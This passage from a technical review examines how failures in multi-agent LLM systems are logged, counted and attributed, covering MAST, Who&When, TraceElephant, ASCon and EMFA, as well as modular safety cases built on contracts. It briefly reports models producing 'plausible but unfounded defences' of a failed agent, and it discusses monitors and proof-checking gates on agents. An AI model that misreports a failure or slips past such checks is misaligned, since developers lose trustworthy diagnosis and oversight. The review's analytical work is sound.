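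The models identified some faults more often when they were shown a normal run of the same task. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, the identification rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools. But the models did 5 to 15 points worse on altered tool responses, perhaps because nothing in the text showed which of two plausible responses was correct.

For most of the faults, the models probably scored low more because they read the traces poorly than because the traces lacked evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a program to compare each faulty trace with a normal run, and found a clear sign of nearly every type of fault. One fault made an agent repeat a tool call at least three times. The version of the trace that DeepSeek read included a count of repeated calls, but DeepSeek listed a loop among its guesses in only 2 of 25 runs. A few lines of code could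 count the repeats, although they might also flag harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues left such a detector to future work.

Seyedghorban and colleagues measured how much damage a fault did, not whether anyone could find it. They delayed either the planner's first model call or its message to the coder by one second, and calculated

amplification = extra running time ÷ injected delay

An amplification of 1 means that a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer. The study ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition, on the small planner–coder system and on ChatDev, a larger system of software-writing agents.

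| System | Delayed model call | Delayed hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Planner–coder, mean | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Planner–coder, median | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev, mean | 48.1 | 59.2 |
| ChatDev, median | 13.9 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues take the higher means as a sign that delays in hand-offs do more harm. ChatDev's medians show the opposite pattern, so a few very slow runs may account for its higher mean. It is also hard to see why a one-second pause, which changes no message, would typically add seven or fourteen seconds. ChatDev's agents may have had longer conversations in some runs than in others. Without knowing how much the normal runs varied, we can't tell how much of the slowdown the delay caused.

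### Why developers record less

Engineers would find more interface failures if developers recorded every message and every effect on the machine, but privacy and security are good reasons not to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* points out that users may type sensitive information that they don't want in a monitoring system. Holloran adds that the company storing the traces probably has looser access controls than the developer has on its own database. Tool outputs may also contain source code or passwords. A developer could record everything in tests that use invented data and much less in public use, but then the trace of a failure that affects a real user might lack the message that caused it.

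Full traces are also expensive to store and read. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the median trace was about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000, too long for four of the five models. Having DeepSeek read all 275 full traces cost $16.45, compared with $1.91 for a compact version with one line per span. DeepSeek was no more accurate with the full traces (21.6%) than with the compact ones (24.8%). This is a good argument for compact traces when faults show up as errors, delays or repeated calls, but a weaker one for interface failures, because the compact version keeps only a short preview of each output and could easily cut off the one wrong value in a long document.

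Some monitoring systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces. The OpenTelemetry conventions support this by specifying fields, such as the operation and the provider, to record as soon as a span begins. The software can use these fields to decide whether to keep the trace, but it decides before anyone knows whether the run will fail.

Wong and Chen note that a program on the user's machine can observe a call to a remote model or tool, but not what happens on the supplier's computers. Developers can record that only if suppliers share it, and suppliers have begun to share more. In October 2026, Anthropic launched a public beta that sends traces from its API and managed agents to developers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). These traces could have exposed the Claude Code bug only if they record what the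 API deletes from the history.

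## Multi-agent logs: how often failures arise between agents and who can find them

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents with different roles work on one task, and the log consists largely of the messages they send one another. Researchers have used these logs to count how often failures arise between agents and to test whether people or models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failed run. Both tasks are difficult because a failure between two agents may not be either agent's fault.

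### What MAST counted

The best-known failure count comes from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, first published in March 2025. It covers more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification; ignoring another agent's message |
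| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early; approving a wrong answer |

Three annotators independently labelled the same 15 runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the categories consistently. It doesn't show that the percentages are accurate, because a language model labelled most of the 1,600 runs.

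The 32.3% isn't a count of interface failures either. Its largest type, at 13.2 percentage points, is an agent whose actions don't match its own reasoning, which happens inside one agent. An agent that ignores another agent's message has probably failed to do its stated job. The closest match to the hotel example is an agent that relies on an assumption when it should have asked for clarification (6.8 points), since the hotel agent's booking tool also assumed something about its input.

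On the other hand, some failures between agents fall into the other groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures among agents that estimate probabilities. In one, later agents produced a confident estimate without checking that the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. The study classed this as inadequate checking, but one could equally say that the later agents made a wrong assumption about their input. Another of the three did not fit any single MAST type well.

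There is less evidence about newer models. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that misalignment persists, and that agents often fail to combine the information they hold between them, even when every message arrives. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a failure more than one label when several causes interact. It examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same problems occur in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues found that agents lost track of the task in some successful runs too.

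MAST's percentages may therefore be out of date. A better model might repeat itself less but still have no more information about the other agents' assumptions. Misalignment between agents would then make up a larger share of failures, even as failures became rarer.

### 150 incidents in working systems

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 anonymised ones from companies. One incident was a clear interface failure. The system found documents by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model, but the component that encoded users' questions kept using the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the language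 model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy found silent degradation, in which a system passes its health checks while producing wrong outputs, in 51% of the incidents. It took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. A large gap is believable because a crash is hard to miss, but the exact figures are less reliable. The study included only incidents that visibly affected users or set off an alert, so the true delay could be longer if silent failures that nobody noticed were counted. A few very long cases could also have raised the average.

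The study can't show how often failures arise between components, because it included only systems with at least two interacting AI components and assigned every incident to a boundary between components. Some of those incidents look like ordinary faults inside one component. For example, a program coordinating the other components spent $2,400 in a weekend on endless retries, because its retry logic didn't wait longer after each failure or exclude the recurring error. The two researchers who classified the incidents reached a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their labels. Outsiders also can't check the anonymised reports, which make up about a third of the total.

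At least one example does not work as described. Paul and Nandy report that a threshold of 0.85, passed from a Python program to a TypeScript program and back, returned as 0.85000000000000001, failed an exact comparison with 0.85, and silently removed 23% of the results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 0.0000000000000001 apart. The two thresholds differ by a tenth of that and round to the same stored value, so the comparison would have succeeded. A less precise format in between could cause a similar bug, but it would produce different digits.

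One of Paul and Nandy's remedies, quality gates between components, suits interface failures well. Their gate for retrieved documents requires an average similarity above 0.62, so it would have caught the drop to 0.41 in the embedding incident. In their tests, gates caught 73% of silent degradation. The tests used a single six-component system and faults the researchers had chosen, so gates may catch less in practice.

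Asking a language model whether a run succeeded may work much worse. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 runs of an agent serving simulated airline and shop customers. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 50%. A language model reading the conversations scored 43%. Success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message.

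A monitor that compared the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs scored 79%, but only 62% on a smaller set of failures with no tool errors. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

### Who&When: three ways to read a log

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, tests failure attribution, the task of finding out why a run failed. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team of agents, and 126 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each task.

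The benchmark compared three ways for a language model to read a log:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left. A log of 64 steps takes six choices.

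*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for all three when the model does not have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Fixed team: agent | Fixed team: step | Assembled team: agent | Assembled team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
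| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

Reading the whole log at once was clearly the best method for finding the agent. All three methods were poor at finding the step, and on the assembled teams they did worse than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif cite somewhat better step scores from the original study, 8.8% for the fixed team and 25.5% for the assembled ones. The difference may come partly from whether the model was given the correct answer.

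### TraceElephant: what each agent received

Who&When's logs contain what the agents produced but not the full input each one received. If an agent doesn't use an important fact, the log may not show whether the agent overlooked it or never got it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs.

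Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, uses a program between each system and its language model to record every request and reply. It also keeps metadata, such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's code. Of its 380 runs, 220 failed: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent and 44 from SWE-Agent, a coding system with one agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

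Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the failures. In the first round, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. The step labels are therefore reasonable but open to dispute, and a model that disagrees with one may sometimes be right.

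Chen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, search each trace for the cause of the failure. It could look up the input and output of any step, and it was told the correct answer or whether the tests had passed.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

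The paper reports that full traces improved accuracy by "up to 76%". This is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more runs out of 220. The paper also once calls the 76% a drop, but going from 30% to 17% is a drop of 43%.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence that records of what passes between components help people find failures. Removing only the inputs lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points, over a third of its correct answers, even though every agent's output was still there. Inputs show whether an agent reasoned badly or was given bad information, and layered explanations often leave them out.

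Even with full traces, the model identified the wrong step 70% of the time. Some mistakes cause no visible trouble until much later. In Magentic-One, the model identified the faulty step in 52% of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Early mistakes often involve the coordinating agent, which may divide up the task wrongly long before another agent fails to complete its part.

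Rerunning the system raised step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. The model proposed up to three suspect steps, replayed the run to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps. Because the replays stopped there, they could show that a change improved the agent's behaviour but not that the task would have succeeded.

Like users' own logs, the recording method would have missed the API's deletions in the Claude Code bug, because they happened after the request arrived. But it would have recorded the setting that triggered them, so a careful engineer could have noticed that Claude Code sent that setting every time.

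### One culprit for every failure

Who&When and TraceElephant both require exactly one decisive step, and the agent that took it gets the blame. But they define the step differently.

In Who&When, as Liao and colleagues formalise it, a step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

i* = min { i : correcting step i turns failure into success }

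In TraceElephant, the decisive step is the one at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a verifier whose job is to catch invented facts approves it at step 6. Who&When attributes the failure to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting step 4 would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant attributes it to the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until the verifier missed the mistake. Chen and colleagues use almost the same example to explain their rule.

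Each answer is useful for a different repair, but a benchmark counts only one as correct. This also makes it risky to compare how often different kinds of agents cause failures. If a developer adds a weak verifier to a system, TraceElephant's rule will move blame from the other agents to the verifier, even if those agents make as many mistakes as before.

Neither definition works well for the hotel agent. Under Who&When's definition, the retriever is at fault, because the tool would have booked the right night if the retriever had returned 03/05. Under TraceElephant's, the planner is probably at fault, because nothing later in the run would have corrected the date once the planner had sent it to the booking tool. Yet the retriever and the planner had both done their stated jobs. Labeling the retriever as the cause could still lead to a working repair, since changing its date format would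 fix the problem. But the engineer would not learn from the label that the retriever and the booking tool read dates differently, and the next tool to use the retriever's dates might then have the opposite problem.

Many failures have no decisive step in TraceElephant's sense. Naagarajan and Streif replayed their agent's 596 failed runs to look for an action that had made success impossible. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. By convention, they marked the step where it gave up in these runs.

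Such conventions can make attribution look easier than it is. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always named the last step, whatever the log contained, was right in 67% to 96% of cases, but it did little better than chance on failures where a replay had confirmed the decisive step. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The methods they tested did not beat it on runs where the agent gave up, though several published methods clearly did on other data.

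In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a failure has a single culprit. They hired three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, to read 289 logs independently and mark every step that had contributed to the failure. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a log from a fixed team of agents. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The experts sometimes disagreed about the right strategy. For example, one might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to write code.

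This is strong evidence that experts don't automatically agree on one cause, but it probably overstates how much they would disagree about the decisive step. In and colleagues asked the experts for every contributing step and deliberately gave them no guidance on what counted. TraceElephant's annotators followed a fixed rule, on some of the same kinds of tasks, and agreed fairly well. Some of the disagreement may also reflect how strict each expert was.

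In and colleagues scored language models on how well they ranked the steps by how many experts had marked each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the fixed team's logs, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter logs of assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for guessing. In and colleagues conclude that models looked incapable on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks were based on wrong assumptions about failure. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the new score gives partial credit for a good ranking, while the older benchmarks give none for a near miss. A model could do well on the new score and still usually get the decisive step wrong. However, a good ranking may be enough for an engineer who can check several steps.

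### Making failures with a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the researchers kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so they knew which agent and step had caused each failure.

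These labels are much more reliable than an expert's judgement, and the benchmark includes coordination errors. But it still attributes every failure to one wrong step by one agent. The hotel agent's fault existed before the run began, because its components used two date conventions that each worked separately. A benchmark could include such failures by changing one component's convention while keeping every step correct by that component's own rules. It would then need to attribute the failure to the interface rather than to an agent.

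### Several culprits: ASCon

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, allow a failure to have several culprits. They describe it as a list of faulty agents, each with a set of faulty steps and types of failure. Their method is a small neural network that reads a log in three stages:

1. It represents each step together with the steps before and after it. It treats the two directions separately, because earlier steps help to show whether a step is wrong and later ones show what it led to.
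2. It builds a summary of each agent from that agent's role and steps, and adds information about the agents it exchanged work with.
3. It combines each step with the summary of the agent that took it, so that it can judge whether the step suits the agent's role.

The tests did not use all of this flexibility. Jiang and colleagues tested step-finding on TracerTraj, a collection of runs from *AgenTracer* whose labels came from replays and injected faults. Each run had one responsible agent and one key step. ASCon found the agent in 81.0% of 790 test runs and the step in 63.3%. The next best method found the step in 52.7%.

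A second test did allow several faulty agents in a run, but had no step labels. ASCon named the faulty agents with an F1 score of 86.5 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missing faulty agents and blaming sound ones. It scored only 31.8 when it also had to match each agent with the right type of failure, so an engineer would often know which agents to suspect but not what had gone wrong.

ASCon also did much worse on unfamiliar logs. Without further training, it found the right step in 20.1% of the Who&When runs, where random guessing would get about 14%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found it in 22.3% of runs alone and 43.5% when also given ASCon's predictions. The two apparently detect different things, so combining them is more promising than using either alone.

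Allowing several culprits helps when two agents both make mistakes, but ASCon's list, like SETA's scores, can't represent a failure in which no individual component is at fault.

### Following an error through the log

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, looks more directly at what agents pass to one another. It uses a language model to turn the log into a graph, where an arrow from one step to another means that the second used information from the first. It follows the arrows backwards from the final wrong answer to find every step that might have contributed. It then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error first appears, where it is passed on or changed, and where it is corrected.

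EMFA separates an error's source from its carriers and symptoms. If a search agent returns the wrong year, a writing agent copies it and the final answer repeats it, only the search agent is a source. EMFA also checks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It then selects up to four suspected sources and uses a language model to predict from the log, without rerunning the system, whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

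Without the check for loops, step accuracy on assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. In a loop, two agents may each respond sensibly to the other's last message, so a method that checks only for a bad step could miss the problem.

EMFA still has to identify the earliest decisive step and the agent that took it. It also uses fixed rules to divide responsibility, such as between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These rules make its answers more consistent, but they may partly fit the method to the way the benchmark's annotators assign blame.

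For the hotel agent, EMFA's arrows would be more useful than its verdict. They would show 05/03 passing from the retriever to the planner and then to the booking tool. If the log included the reservation for 3 May, an engineer could see that the date's meaning changed between the planner and the tool. EMFA might attribute the failure to the tool for changing the date, because it has to pick a component.

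*LongRCA Bench* (2026) also found hand-offs useful for locating failures. Its method compares the instructions one agent gave with what the next agent did. It found the exact step in 24.1% of 1,140 long failed runs, compared with 13.2% for the strongest alternative. The study does not show that the method would still perform best if all methods had the same computing budget.

### The best results so far

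| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracerTraj | Replays and injected faults | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When | Experts | EMFA | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| TraceElephant | Experts with full traces | Search and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Human annotators | Hand-off comparison | – | 24.1% |

The Who&When figures combine EMFA's results on both kinds of team, weighted by the number of runs. The rows can't be ranked because their logs and labels differ. ASCon's high score on TracerTraj is also partly due to its training on 3,208 other runs from the same collection.

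On Who&When, the only benchmark here with results for both newer methods, EMFA has a small lead, finding the right step in the equivalent of 82 of 184 runs, compared with 80 for DeepSeek with ASCon's help. On the fixed team, EMFA's reported improvement of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best method amounts to two of 58 runs. EMFA's results also depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-4o, it found the right step in half of the assembled teams' runs, but with three newer open models it did so in about 40%, below the previous best of 45.6%.

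Attribution has still improved a great deal since the first Who&When tests. A tool that finds the right agent two times out of three can save an engineer time, provided the engineer uses its answer as a starting point. These scores are weak evidence of how well a tool finds interface failures, since it gets no credit for answering that the fault lay in the communication between two agents.

If a tool could attribute failures to the interface, it might do so whenever it failed to find a mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked models whether a failed coding run was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task, and found a similar problem. Weaker models too often attributed the failure to the task and produced plausible but unfounded defences of the agent. The best model, which could run code and tests, reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the 0.929 among human annotators. Developers could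 reduce the risk by requiring the tool to name the two conflicting assumptions and point to the message where they conflicted.

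## Modular safety cases: arguing from safe parts to a safe system

Engineers can also look for conflicting assumptions before a system runs, while they are writing its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power, rail and oil often require one. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, note that interest in safety cases grew considerably after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, when the public inquiry called for them.

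A typical safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform is 490 to 660 pages long, according to *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012). Few people could keep all of that in mind, so engineers divide the argument into parts. They then risk missing faults between the parts, as does anyone who explains a system one layer at a time.

### A small safety case

Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines. A rectangle contains a goal, a claim the argument has to support. A parallelogram contains a strategy for breaking a goal into smaller goals, and a circle refers to evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond marks anything unfinished.

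Nobody would write a safety case for the hotel agent, but it makes a convenient example.

| Element | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The agent reserves a room for the night of the conference | Strategy 1 |
| Context 1 | The conference programme gives the date in figures | – |
| Strategy 1 | Argue that each component does its stated job | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
| Goal 2 | The retriever returns the date in the programme | The retriever's tests |
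| Goal 3 | The planner passes the date on unchanged | Logs of earlier runs |
| Goal 4 | The booking tool reserves the date it receives | The tool's tests |

Goal 1 is false on 132 dates a year, even though every branch ends in evidence and the argument looks complete. The weak point is Strategy 1, which rests on the unstated premise that the booking will be correct if all three components do their jobs. GSN allows an assumption to be attached to the strategy, saying that all the components read dates in the same order, but does not require it.

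### Kelly's modules

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) set out a method for assembling a safety case from separate modules. It was prompted by aircraft whose functions share a pool of computers, which lets engineers change which computer runs each function. Writing a safety case for every possible arrangement would be far too expensive, and a case for just one would be out of date after the first change. Kelly divided the argument along the same lines as the system, so that engineers could replace one module of the argument and leave the others alone.

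For this to work, each module has to declare seven things:

1. the goals it argues for
2. the evidence it presents
3. the context it defines, including its assumptions
4. the goals it leaves for some other module to support
5. the goals it borrows from particular modules
6. the evidence it borrows from them
7. the context it borrows from them

The second and third items are unusual. A programmer who uses a software library normally expects to see only what it offers and what it needs. Kelly thought a safety argument needed more. Two modules can each be convincing while relying on assumptions that contradict each other, so a module has to expose all its evidence and context, however deep in the argument they appear. Kelly illustrates the risk with the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight after reusing software from an earlier model.

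When the argument in one module relies on a goal supported in another, the module includes an *away goal*, which states that goal and names the other module. Readers can then see the dependency and find the support for it. Kelly gives the example of a system with three functions. The argument in the top-level module is that the system is safe because each function is safe. That only follows if the functions don't interfere with one another, so the module includes "All functions are independent" as an away goal.

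Engineers join two modules in three steps. They look for goals that one module needs and the other supports, check that the two modules' evidence and context are consistent, and check that everything one module borrows from the other exists there. They record the matched goals, the evidence and context they judged consistent, and the borrowed items in a table called a *safety case contract*. If someone later rewrites a module, the overall argument still holds as long as the new version keeps to the contract.

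Kelly admitted that the consistency check is "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". For instance, one module's failure analysis might treat two parts as independent when a system model in another module shows that one depends on the other. Different kinds of analysis may also describe the same failure in different terms, which makes a contradiction hard to spot.

Kelly also warned that joining the arguments for individual parts would not produce a complete argument for the system, because combined effects and interactions need their own modules. The hotel agent's case would need a module with an argument that the components handle dates consistently, and someone would have to recognize that this module was needed.

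### What an industrial trial changed

In 2006 a consortium of aerospace companies tried the method on an aircraft system, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe the difficulties they had.

The contract tables caused much of the trouble. A table could record that a goal in one module supported a goal in another, but it had no place to record why. The tables were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so readers of the argument couldn't see the connection. Fenn and colleagues replaced them with small GSN arguments, each with its own strategy, context and justification. A module that needs support now points to one of these contracts instead of directly to another module, so engineers can change where the support comes from without editing the module that needs it.

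An example from Fenn and colleagues shows why the contract has to contain more than two matching goals. A module about applications depends on the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between them. The matching claim in the architecture module is about partitioning, which keeps programs apart, but context lower in that module limits the argument to partitions p and q. An engineer who compared only the two main claims might put an application in a third partition, where the argument doesn't apply. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the contract to include any lower-level context that narrows the claim.

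They also found Kelly's consistency check unrealistic in its simplest form. Teams that work separately rarely describe the same things, so their contexts almost never match directly. The architecture team may refer to operating modes that the applications team has never heard of. Fenn and colleagues instead ask whether the offered claim meets the need in the circumstances where the need arises, and whether both modules' contexts can be true at once. These questions are better and easier to answer, but they still require experts, and the paper says that arguing compatibility needs further work. It also reports problems with the notation but doesn't count the conflicts that the contracts exposed, so it provides little evidence of how many interface failures the contracts would prevent.

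### Folding detail away

A safety case divided into modules still has just as much to read. In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside let readers fold part of a GSN diagram into a single node and reopen it to see the detail. Folding reduced part of a real safety case, for keeping unmanned aircraft away from other traffic, from 45 nodes to 6.

They represent a hierarchical safety case as ⟨N, l, →, ≤⟩. N is the set of nodes, l gives each node's type, and → connects each node to those that support it or give its context. The last symbol records the folding, with n < m meaning that node n is inside node m. The rules for folding include the following:

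- The group must be connected and have a single node at the top.
- A group that starts with a strategy must end in strategies or evidence, and one that starts with a goal must end in goals or evidence.
- A group of reasoning steps can become a single evidence node only if every branch inside it reaches evidence.
- Two folded groups can't partly overlap. Either they are separate or one is entirely inside the other.

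Denney and colleagues prove that folding never alters the underlying argument. If folding part of h produces h′, and the operation sk unfolds everything, then sk(h′) = sk(h).

These rules concern the shape of the diagram and ignore the text in the boxes. Context, assumptions and justifications all go inside the folded node, which is almost the opposite of Kelly's rule that a module must expose all its context. Denney and Whiteside had considered leaving them outside, but thought the diagram would be too cluttered. If the hotel agent's safety case included the assumption that dates arrive month first, a reader could fold the whole argument about the booking tool into one evidence node, and the failure would be recorded inside that node but left out of the summary.

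The developer also decides which parts of the argument to hide. In a safety case for NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft, the developer hid two goals as unimportant: that a piece of autopilot software had been properly initialised, and that the current, previous and next waypoints were properly defined. These goals may well have been trivial in that system, but both concern the state in which one piece of software receives something from another, and in a different system the fault could lie there.

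Denney and colleagues say that reviewers must still read the entire safety case, not just the folded version. Their rules also preserve one kind of warning, because a folded node counts as unfinished if anything inside it is unfinished. It should be possible to mark any folded node that contains an assumption about another component in the same way, which would take up very little space in the diagram.

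### Contracts and the links between them

Kelly's contracts are records of an agreement between two arguments. Computer scientists use the word for something more precise. An *assume–guarantee contract* is a pair K = (A, G), where A = {A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub>} is a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees. We can treat each statement as the set of behaviours in which it is true, and the component C as the set of behaviours it allows. Then C satisfies the contract if

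C ∩ A<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ A<sub>n</sub> ⊆ G

The guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions hold, but if even one is false, the contract requires nothing of the component. Every component can therefore satisfy its contract even when the system fails, which is close to a formal description of an interface failure.

To rule this out, someone has to show that the assumptions are true. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, do this by linking contracts. Each link, which they call a refinement, runs from a statement X in one contract to an assumption A in another. It is valid if X ⊆ A, meaning that A is true whenever X is.

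Their 2024 example is a system with three components. The system and each component have a contract, and four links connect the contracts. Each of these eight items has its own assurance module. A contract's module gives the argument from its assumptions to its guarantee, while a link's module gives the argument from the statement at one end to the assumption at the other. Specialists can write the modules without learning the theory behind them. If a company replaces a component with one whose guarantee is slightly different, it has to revise the modules for that component and its links, but can leave the rest alone.

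The components in the example depend on one another in a chain, so the design fits the hotel agent well. Let D be the date of the conference.

| Contract | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| System | A<sub>1</sub>: the programme contains D; A<sub>5</sub>: the hotel has reserved a room for D | G<sub>1</sub>: the guest has a room on the conference night |
| Retriever | A<sub>2</sub>: the programme contains D | G<sub>2</sub>: the retriever returns D, day first |
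| Planner | A<sub>3</sub>: the planner receives D, day first | G<sub>3</sub>: the planner sends D, day first |
| Booking tool | A<sub>4</sub>: the tool receives D, month first | G<sub>4</sub>: the hotel has reserved a room for D |

The four links run from A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>2</sub>, from G<sub>2</sub> to A<sub>3</sub>, from G<sub>3</sub> to A<sub>4</sub> and from G<sub>4</sub> to A<sub>5</sub>. All four contracts hold, and so do three of the links. The link from G<sub>3</sub> to A<sub>4</sub> fails because the date is sent day first, but A<sub>4</sub> requires the tool to receive it month first. The engineer writing that module would discover this without running the agent or looking inside any component.

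In a later paper, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) suggest asking whether the first statement in each link can be true while the second is false. If so, engineers can either change the component to meet the expectation or relax the expectation, though relaxing it will probably require changes elsewhere. For example, the retriever's developers might switch to month-first dates, or the tool's developers might accept dates that spell out the month and ask everyone else to send them that way.

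### If nobody writes the assumption down

Suppose the contracts don't specify the order of day and month. The planner guarantees that it sends D, and the tool assumes that it receives D. The link is now valid, and all eight modules may look sound.

When the booking tool receives 05/03 for 5 March, its contract's only assumption is true, but the tool reserves a room for 3 May. It therefore doesn't satisfy the contract as written. Leaving two words out of the contract has turned an interface failure into a component failure.

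McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) also ask whether a contract's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions are true. Someone who knows the booking tool well might answer that it could, if a date had the day first. Someone who relied on the tool's tests would probably miss this, because those tests always put the month first. The 2024 paper states that contract theory provides no insight into how a system behaves, and that experts have to verify that the contracts are complete. The method is therefore much better at comparing written assumptions than at finding unwritten ones.

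The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with an autonomous ferry. An earlier attempt at a single safety case for the ferry needed too many nodes, and some of the companies involved might not want to share all their details, so the paper uses contracts for the main parts of the navigation system. A situational awareness component estimates where obstacles are, a planning component chooses the ferry's next movement, and a positioning system carries it out.

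In the published outline, the planning component is responsible for keeping the ferry a safe distance from obstacles, and it assumes that it receives all *estimated* data about them. But if the sensors never detect a kayak, there is no estimate to pass on, and every assumption could be true while the ferry heads straight for the kayak. The table is only an outline, and the full contracts may well cover this. Still, the example shows that the question about contracts is useful even when two components' statements seem to fit together.

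The evidence for the method is mostly the authors' experience. They argue reasonably that smaller modules are easier to write and reuse, but they didn't compare how many faults engineers found with and without the method. Any argument from contracts to a safe system also depends on the rules for combining the contracts, since there are proofs that safe parts can make an unsafe system.

### Contracts that an agent has to prove

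Most contracts in a safety case describe components before anyone uses them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies contracts to an AI agent while it works. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call respects the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily.

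Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. If x is the current state of the task, the contract requires that

B(x) ⇔ spending ≤ €2,000, and the passport has gone only to the consulate, and every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7

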